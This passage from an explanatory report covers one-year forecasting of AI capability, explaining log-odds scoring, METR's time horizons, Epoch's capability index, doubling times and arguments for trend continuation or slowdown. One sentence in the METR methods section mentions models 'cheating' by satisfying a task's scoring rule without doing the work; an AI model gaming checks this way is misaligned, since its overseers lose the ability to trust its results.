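# Forecasting AI capability one year ahead when the trend may or may not continue

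## What a one-year forecast predicts, and on what scale

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a stated date. Most forecasts start from measurements of past models' capabilities, which have risen steeply. In 2019, the best language model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two seconds. By April 2026, the best model did so on tasks that take roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, a science-visualisation group that collects such data. Some forecasters extend the recent trend, others expect it to flatten or steepen, and some plan for one more year of gains followed by a stop. They disagree mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date.

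One year is a useful span for a forecast because people make commitments about that far ahead. Companies and governments set annual budgets, and a developer that plans to train a very large model next autumn must already have arranged most of the chips and electricity. A one-year forecast can inform those commitments, and people can check it after only a year. Test builders also rely on such forecasts. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that the organisation mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

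### Four things to forecast

The claim that AI will be much better at programming in a year may refer to a test score, the work a model can do, what the public can use, or what changes in the world. A release from November 2026 shows how much these can differ. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, FrontierSWE v2, up from its predecessor's 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. As evidence of the work the model can do, Anthropic described an experiment in which an engineer asked it for a prototype operating system. Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Anthropic chose this example, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often such projects succeed. Paying subscribers can use Fable 5.2, but Mythos 5.2, which has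 the same underlying model, is available only to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

A forecast of AI capability does not by itself predict AI's effects on the world. On four tests of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), the best models now score between 66% and 93%, up from between 1% and 20% in 2024. Yet Globaia, which takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, also reports Stanford's finding that agent deployment is still in single digits across most business functions.

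A forecaster can be right about a model's test scores and wrong about its usefulness or availability. By 2018, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Availability can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended access and later restored it. During the suspension, someone who had predicted the model's abilities exactly would still have been wrong about what customers could use.

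Laboratories also have models that outsiders cannot use. From August to October 2026, METR studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic using benchmark scores for unreleased models. Its estimate was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), mainly because, as Globaia notes, METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Public data therefore lag behind the most capable models by an interval that outsiders cannot measure. They can also lag behind the most capable public models. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it skips some releases for lack of capacity and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. The highest figure on that page next December will therefore depend partly on which models METR has had the capacity to measure.

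### Percentage scores and log-odds

The most familiar measure is the percentage of a test that a model gets right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that near the bottom and top of this scale, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The best score on ARC-AGI-1, a test built from visual puzzles, has risen from 18% to 98.5%, so the next model can gain at most 1.5 points there, however capable it is. The usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%, because guessing alone gives about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can hold the best attainable score below 100%.

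Saturation makes it hard even to state a long-range forecast as a percentage score. Second Thoughts observed in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's models, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge those models did not exist yet.

A simple transformation removes the floor and the ceiling. If p is the success rate, then

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At a 50% success rate, the ratio of successes to failures is 1, so the log-odds are 0. At 5% there is one success for every 19 failures, so the log-odds are ln(1/19) = −2.94. At 95% there are 19 successes for every failure, which gives +2.94. The move from 5% to 50% is therefore as large on this scale as the move from 50% to 95%. Another step of the same size raises the success rate from 95% to only 99.7%.

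On FrontierSWE, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, a gain of 13.6 percentage points. In log-odds, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.84, a gain of 0.59. On a test where the older model had already scored 90%, the same log-odds gain would have raised the score only four points, to about 94%. A reader who looked only at percentages would see rapid progress on the first test and almost none on the second.

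### The time horizon

METR measures AI capability as a length of time instead of a test score. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. The advantage, as Second Thoughts explains, is that almost any task can be measured by how long it takes a person, so one trend line can include both a model that could barely write a coherent paragraph and one that writes complex programs.

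METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic scoring rule. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then gives each AI model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, in which the model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the work.

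For each model METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In terms of odds the curve has a simple form:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how fast success falls off as tasks grow longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on one-hour tasks. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which on this curve corresponds to tasks of just under two and a half minutes. A smaller β would widen these gaps. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. One of its researchers estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, nearly all free of errors.

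A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and a model's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison resembles a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, since the tasks come without the background that an established employee would have.

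Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons also differ by subject, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. The estimates depend on the edition of the task suite as well. When METR (2026) moved to its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The new values generally fell within the old margins of error, but a forecast should still name the edition, the subject and the success rate.

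### The capability index

A capability index combines many tests into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They suppose that every model m has a capability C and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, on a common scale, and that

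log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D) scores 50% on it. The slope (α) measures how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer fits C, D and α together to all the observed scores. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the procedure can compare two models that have no test in common.

A forecast on the index can be converted into a forecast of a test score using the benchmark's difficulty and slope. If the difficulty is 155 and the slope is 0.3 per index point, a model at 150 has log-odds of −1.5 and should score 18%, while a model at 160 should score 82%. Epoch AI publishes fitted curves of this kind for individual benchmarks.

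A single capability or difficulty number has no meaning on its own, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and in principle ten points are the same step anywhere on it, so steady progress appears as a straight line. This relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found exceptions in Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

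Index points also convert, roughly, into time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of METR's horizon. Ho and colleagues, working in their own units before the rescaling, fitted

time horizon = exp( 3.69 × C − 4.58 )

and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With GPT-5's capability of 2.65 the formula yields about 181 minutes, where METR measured 137. An error of that size is small on a scale that runs from seconds to days, though it would matter to anyone who had bet on the exact figure.

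Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, built largely on private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so forecasters have to specify which index they mean.

### Yearly factors and the shapes of curves

Researchers usually express growth in the time horizon as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For a one-year forecast the more useful number is the yearly factor, which is how many times larger the quantity is after a year:

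yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 1.71 times in a year and grows by a factor of about 3.3. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times and grows by a factor of 8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then be followed a year later by one with a horizon of about 3 hours 17 minutes at the slower rate, or 8 hours at the faster rate. Which doubling time better describes recent years depends on the period and the models included in the fit.

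The same growth can look linear, exponential or as if it is levelling off, depending on the scale. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains 15 index points each year, assuming that every 5 points doubles the horizon. It also shows the models' scores on the benchmark from the earlier example.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 150 | 165 | 180 |
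| 50% time horizon | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Benchmark score | 18% | 95% | 99.9% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon multiplies by eight each year, and the benchmark score gains 77 points and then fewer than five. All three rows describe the same progress. A flattening benchmark percentage therefore doesn't by itself show a slowdown, and a forecast that "the trend will continue" is incomplete without a scale.

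On the time horizon, the main views about the future correspond to three families of curves. Let H₀ be today's horizon, t the time from now and d the current doubling time. Exponential growth is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before.

An S-curve is nearly exponential at first and then levels off:

H(t) = L / ( 1 + (L/H₀ − 1) × e^(−rt) )

It assumes a ceiling L and a growth rate that starts near r and shrinks as the horizon approaches that ceiling.

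In faster-than-exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes a fraction q of the time of its predecessor, then

H(t) = H₀ × 2^n, where n = ln( 1 − (1 − q) × t/d ) / ln q

This assumes that something keeps shortening the doubling time, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. The formula reaches infinity at time d/(1 − q), so it can plausibly describe only part of history.

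Over one year these curves stay fairly close together. If each starts with an underlying doubling time of four months, the exponential multiplies the horizon by 8, an S-curve with its ceiling at 100 times today's level multiplies it by 7.5, and an S-curve with its ceiling at ten times today's level multiplies it by 4.7. An accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, multiplies it by about 10.4. After three years the same assumptions give 512 for the exponential, 84 and just under 10 for the two S-curves, and nearly four million for the accelerating curve. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the curve's shape and still be within about a factor of two after one year. Mistaking a seven-month doubling time for a four-month one produces a slightly larger error.

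### Where the frontier stands

The highest public score on the capability index is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia's report of Epoch AI's data. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out fifteen months earlier. Claude Fable 5 led a summer 2026 edition of the index at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Subtracting scores in one edition from those in another is risky because Epoch refits every score when new results come in. The original GPT-4, for example, scored 126 in the summer edition and 122 in November.

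The time horizon has no measurement as recent as the index's. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In mid-November, the latest value Globaia listed was still April's, at roughly 17 hours. The index can be used to make a rough estimate of the current horizon. At 5 points per doubling, a 24-point lead over GPT-5 means close to five doublings of GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 64 hours. Nobody has measured a horizon that long, and the five-point rule dates from the index's launch, when models were much weaker. A forecast of the horizon for late 2027 therefore has to start from either a measurement that is months old and at the limit of its test, or a converted figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

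## The case for extending the recent trend

The simplest one-year forecast assumes that AI capability will keep improving at its recent rate. People who favour it don't have to believe the rate will last for ever. They argue that it has lasted for years while the methods behind it changed repeatedly, so anyone who predicts a break next year needs a reason to expect it then. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will slow within ten years but has no idea when. The chance that the slowdown begins next year is then about 10%, so continuation is still the best single forecast for that year.

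*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports METR's time horizon for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. It stayed close to one exponential trend while developers made models far larger, trained them to follow instructions, connected them to software tools and began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

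The capability index rises about as regularly. Ho and colleagues' statistical model uses no information about dates or training compute, yet the scores it gives frontier models rise almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This yearly rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The trend's regularity could still be an accident of the tests. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), takes the clarity of METR's trend as a sign that it measures something real. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar pace to the less messy ones. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, the AI researcher Julian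 Schrittwieser's 2025 essay on misreading exponentials paired METR's chart with GDPval, an OpenAI test that draws its tasks from healthcare, finance, manufacturing and other fields. These checks make it less likely that the growth is peculiar to one set of tasks, but they don't establish that it is equally fast on all kinds of tasks.

### Fitting the line and extending it

The forecaster starts by keeping only models that were at the frontier when they came out. Otherwise a run of small, cheap releases would drag the line down, although it has no bearing on what the best model can do. The next step is to take the logarithm of each horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and to fit that line to the release dates by least squares:

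ln H = a + b × (release date)

doubling time = ln 2 / b

Two of the models METR measured give a rough estimate of the doubling time. The time horizon grew 3,300-fold from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 193 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted all the frontier models and obtained 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

A forecaster can extend the trend by reading next year's value off the fitted line or by adding a year's growth to the latest model's value. The two forecasts differ whenever the latest model lies above or below the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the two approaches on the costs of dozens of technologies and found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

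This method is easy to apply to the capability index. In the November 2026 edition, the frontier gained 52 points in the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about 14 a year. Adding that to Fable 5.2's score of 174 gives a forecast of 188 for November 2027. Measuring the slope from GPT-5 instead gives about 19 points a year and a forecast of 193. The higher forecast implies a time horizon twice as long, by the rule that five points correspond to one doubling.

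The last step is to estimate an interval, usually by drawing models at random from the list, allowing repeats, and refitting the line thousands of times to see how much the answer varies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software industry, does this for METR's 50% and 80% horizons. It leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, resamples the rest 10,000 times, and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because only the models are resampled, the range doesn't reflect how much the answer depends on the choice of tasks.

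Kwa and colleagues resampled the tasks and the runs. They noticed that errors in different models' time horizons tend to be correlated. If a task suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. METR therefore knows the growth rate better than it knows any one model's horizon.

The same procedure can forecast reliability. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, but it was four to six times shorter. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so Ord infers that in about 14 months models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks they now complete half the time. If the doubling time is four months, this would take eight months.

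### The choice of window

The forecaster must also choose how far back the data should go, which affects the result more than any other choice. METR's original fit, from 2019 onwards, gave a doubling time of 207 days. Its later fits, on the current task suite, give 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The table extends each trend from there.

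| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Yearly factor | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 | 41 hours | 5,400 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 83 hours | 187,000 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 206 hours | 18 million hours |

The forecasts in all three rows extend the trend. After one year, the highest is five times the lowest. After five years, it is about 3,300 times the lowest, and the forecasts range from under three years of one person's work to about 9,000 years. The advice to extend the trend is therefore fairly informative about next year but gives almost no information about 2031.

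The published intervals don't cover this uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues report an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which would take a 12-hour horizon to between 34 and 55 hours in a year. The forecasts from the two shorter windows lie far outside that range.

A long window includes more models, which makes the estimated slope more stable, but it assumes that 2019 and 2026 belong to the same trend. A short window reflects recent conditions, but a lucky run can look like a new rate. When Kwa and colleagues first noticed faster growth in 2024 and early 2025, they had only seven frontier models from those years and said they had low confidence in the faster trend. The measured rate also depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding problems from open-source projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their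 own tasks. They suspect the gap is partly because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take someone new to the project.

In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Nikola Jurkovic, one of the paper's co-authors, extrapolated the trend from two time windows to estimate when AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours). They would do so by the end of 2029 if the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, or by the end of 2027 if it doubles every four. His best guess was that future models would be closer to the four-month trend.

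A 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 times to reach a working month. Counting from February 2026, that would happen by spring 2028 on the 207-day trend, by June 2027 on the 131-day trend, and by January 2027 on the 89-day trend. Even the latest of these dates is more than a year before the one Jurkovic gave for the long-run rate, because the models of 2025 rose above that trend line. He also advised against extending the lines much beyond a working month, which the fastest trend reaches within a year, because he expects AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then.

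### The break in 2024

A short window is justified if the rate of progress really changed. Ho and colleagues tested for this by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of frontier models, with the date where the lines meet estimated from the data. The estimated date was April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a 1.95-fold increase. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, these slopes correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months.

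Those figures are close to METR's, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to METR's horizons. The break itself is also uncertain. The increase was just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. When they ran the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed.

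Later evidence is more persuasive. If the faster growth of 2024 had been a chance cluster of good models, the models that followed should have fallen back towards the old trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, followed by a large but unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, also finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months in recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Its author cautions that METR measures only coding tasks, on which AI companies focus disproportionately. For software, then, a trend fitted to data from 2023 or 2024 onwards has better support than one fitted from 2019, but forecasts for other kinds of work need their own data.

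The cause of the change is unclear. Ho and colleagues credit reasoning models with much of the progress after September 2024, but the break in their fit came several months before developers released any such models. A forecaster can extend the faster rate without knowing its cause, but cannot be very confident about how long it will last.

### Extending a percentage

When a forecaster extends a trend in test scores, the choice of scale matters as much as the choice of time window. Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% over the past year. The forecaster can predict 30% for next year by adding another ten percentage points, 36% by repeating the increase in log-odds, or 40% by doubling the score again.

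| | Last year | Now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| Exponential | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 160% |

The log-odds row is easiest to calculate from the odds. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25. Multiplying by 2.25 again gives odds of 9 to 16, which is a score of 36%.

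After one year the three methods' forecasts are only ten points apart, so they would be hard to tell apart from a single result. By the third year the exponential predicts an impossible score, and the straight line would eventually do so too.

Extrapolating in log-odds is also consistent with the evidence from the capability index. If capability rises linearly over time, the index's formula implies that the log-odds of every benchmark score also rise linearly, each at its own slope. The method can't be used on a test where every model scores 0%, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity and there is no slope to extend.

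### How well trend lines have predicted other technologies

AI has too short a history to show how often trends of this kind break. Farmer and Lafond turned to other technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out, so a good or bad year permanently shifts the starting point for later ones. From this they derived the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead that relies on m past yearly changes:

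expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

Here K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, and the fraction involving m corrects for having to estimate K from few data. The first term in the last bracket, t, comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date. The second, t²/m, comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the line.

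With five past changes, the last bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 for a forecast five years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so it is 2.9 times as large at five years. These errors are logarithmic, so if a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of two, a five-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of more than seven. Having the wrong slope accounts for one-sixth of the squared error at one year and half of it at five years. The rest comes from new shocks, which no study of past data could remove.

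Farmer and Lafond then ran a back-test, which applies a forecasting method to past data and checks the results against what happened next. For each technology, they stepped through the record year by year, estimated the trend from the latest five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast period as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast progress tended to come together, as did slow years. When they allowed for this, the theory matched the record. Over periods of up to 11 years, they found no statistically significant bias towards predicting too much or too little progress.

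The records included several clear breaks in trend, which Farmer and Lafond left in, so the error figures already allow for breaks. They concluded that breaks were neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that accuracy improved with longer windows, up to 16 years, the longest they could test properly. This is an argument for METR's long window, but it would not hold for a series whose underlying rate has doubled.

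Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster would not have known in advance which ones to drop, so the remaining 53 make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The time horizon also improves faster, even at a doubling time of 207 days, than any technology in the sample. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by an average of 57% a year, with yearly shocks large enough to multiply or divide the cost by 2.3. Since the technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, an error of a factor of two or three in a one-year forecast of the time horizon would not be surprising.

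Starting from an old measurement adds to the error. A forecast for December 2027 that starts from the 12-hour estimate of February 2026 covers 22 months rather than 12. With five past changes, the bracketed term rises from 1.2 to 2.5, which increases the typical error by more than 40%.

### Why people extend trends too little

People usually underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate it by intuition, a tendency researchers now call exponential growth bias. In experiments that the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, people's estimates of growing series were far too low. Saïd Business School, writing about Covid-19, describes leaders who treat exponential growth as linear, act too late and then overshoot. Bazely Lab's *Pandemic Pedagogy Chronicles Part 1* (2020) connects the bias to invasive plants, which are cheapest to remove early in an invasion,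 when they don't look like a serious problem.

Forecasting the time horizon in equal steps instead of equal factors can be a large mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. Adding another 11 hours gives a forecast of 23 hours for February 2027, while multiplying by 12 again gives 144. Even the slowest trend in METR's data gives 41 hours. Professionals can make similar errors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher abandoned the idea that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

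In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski suggests ways to make exponential growth easier to grasp. By the rule of 72, a quantity that grows x% a month doubles in about 72/x months, so one that grows 18% a month doubles about every four months. Ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase. He also recommends writing predictions down, because people who failed to imagine the growth tend to forget afterwards that they had failed.

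Some forecasters expect a trend to level off sooner than it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the World Energy Outlook repeatedly expected additions of solar power to flatten, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. The essay gives first place in its list of such errors to a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026. Because the examples were hand-picked, they can't show how often predictions of a levelling-off fail. A bias towards predicting a plateau too early also doesn't make any particular trend exponential. An epidemic grows exponentially until too few people are left to infect, so extending its early curve for long enough would greatly overestimate its spread.

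Forecasters can also expect too little by assuming that AI systems will only get better at what they already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do at the time. The table doesn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Later that decade, when the leading systems mostly classified and predicted, an influential book on the economics of AI described them as "prediction machines", a description that soon looked narrow because of language models.

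Erdil finds the same assumption in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts from research suggesting that language models could affect 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu assumes that the total cost of each of these tasks falls by about 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects that every input describes the systems of the early 2020s, while the forecast covers a decade.

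Erdil thinks trend lines often predict the rate of progress better than other methods on tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they can't do at all, he prefers to reason from how hard the task is, using the human brain as a guide to the computation and data it might take. His objection to trend lines matters less over one year than over ten, because fewer new skills have time to appear, but it still affects plans. An employer who reserves a job for people throughout 2027 because models do it badly today is forecasting that models won't get better at it, and recent history doesn't particularly support that forecast.

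### Whether a trend needs a mechanism

The history of other technologies suggests that a trend can be extended about as accurately without a theory of its cause as with one. This is evidence against the objection that, if nobody knows why the time horizon doubles, nobody has grounds for expecting it to double again. Researchers have two rival rules for forecasting falling costs. The generalised form of Moore's law is that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and it includes no explanation. Wright's law is that they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, on the theory that manufacturers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two and finds that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one rule produced a large error, the other usually produced a similar error in the same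 direction.

The two rules often agree because production tends to grow exponentially. As long as it does, learning from experience produces a steady fall in cost each year, so a forecast based on time alone works about as well as one based on experience. Accounting for experience becomes useful when production speeds up or slows down, but the forecaster then has to predict production first, and may get that wrong.

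AI developers have steadily increased the computing power they use for training, and researchers have found more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, a little over half the overall trend, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If compute and efficiency keep growing at their usual rates, a forecast that tracks them separately should be close to one that simply extends the overall trend.

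Knowing the inputs helps identify what could end the trend. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend, and that limits on computing power could slow it down. A forecaster who can show that one of these factors will change substantially in the coming year has a good reason to depart from the trend. Jurkovic, relying on work by Epoch AI, places a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2030, too late to affect a forecast for the end of 2027.

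## The case for expecting a slowdown

People who expect a slowdown argue that nothing grows exponentially forever, and that a long exponential often turns out to be a series of S-curves, each of which began with a new idea. They also argue that developers can't keep adding computing power, chips, electricity and training data as fast as they have in recent years. Both arguments may hold for the 2030s without holding for 2027, so a one-year forecaster has to ask when each slowdown would begin.

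### A stack of S-curves

A new technique usually improves fast while the easy gains last and then levels off. If another technique arrives as the first one flattens, overall progress continues, and the combined record can look like a single exponential. On this view, the trend in AI continues only if new ideas keep arriving in time, which nobody can guarantee.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this view into a forecast. They used METR's results for 15 frontier models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Their hypothesis is that base models (language models without special training in reasoning) improved exponentially until the cost of making them larger became prohibitive, and that reasoning training then kept the overall trend going. In their model

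time horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here B is the quality of the base model and R the quality of its reasoning training. Each follows an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the release date, and R is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The two parts multiply because reasoning training amplifies what the base model can already do. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as one curve after another flattens, and levels off once the last has flattened. A long run of exponential growth can therefore be followed soon by a plateau.

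An S-curve's inflection point is the date when its growth starts to slow, halfway to the ceiling. The fit put this date at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's original seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. A simpler fit, with one S-curve for everything, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and offered the plateau as an alternative with similar support in the data.

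The single curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which this curve put in June 2025. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was o3's, at 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The two-part model allowed more growth, but its forecast was also too low. It follows METR's original trend until July 2026, which gives a horizon of five to seven hours for that month, but the best AI model had already reached roughly 17 hours in April. By June both of the two-part model's curves had passed their midpoints, so neither could double again. That left room for less than a fourfold increase in the horizon, or fewer than ten points on the capability index. The highest score on the index rose from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released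 in June, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The two scores come from different editions of the index, so part of the rise could come from revisions, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in July.

The single curve appeared to fit better partly because of the choice of scale. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured the error in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted the horizon's logarithm. With horizons in minutes, a curve that misses GPT-2's two seconds by one minute is wrong by a factor of about 30 but adds only 1 to the squared error, while a curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds nearly 190. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models rather than the six years of earlier growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, and that they had judged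 every curve on the same few data points they had used to fit it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also proposes different statistical models for estimating the horizons.

None of this refutes the idea of stacked S-curves. Reasoning training may have a higher ceiling than the fit implied, or another technique may already have taken over. But the attempt to predict the date of the slowdown from the curve alone failed, so a forecaster who wants a date has to look at what drives the growth.

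### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The most specific reason to expect a slowdown soon concerns reinforcement learning, which developers used to teach language models to reason at length. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Reinforcement learning is inefficient because, as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains, the model may write out a whole chain of reasoning before it gets any feedback, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback after every token.

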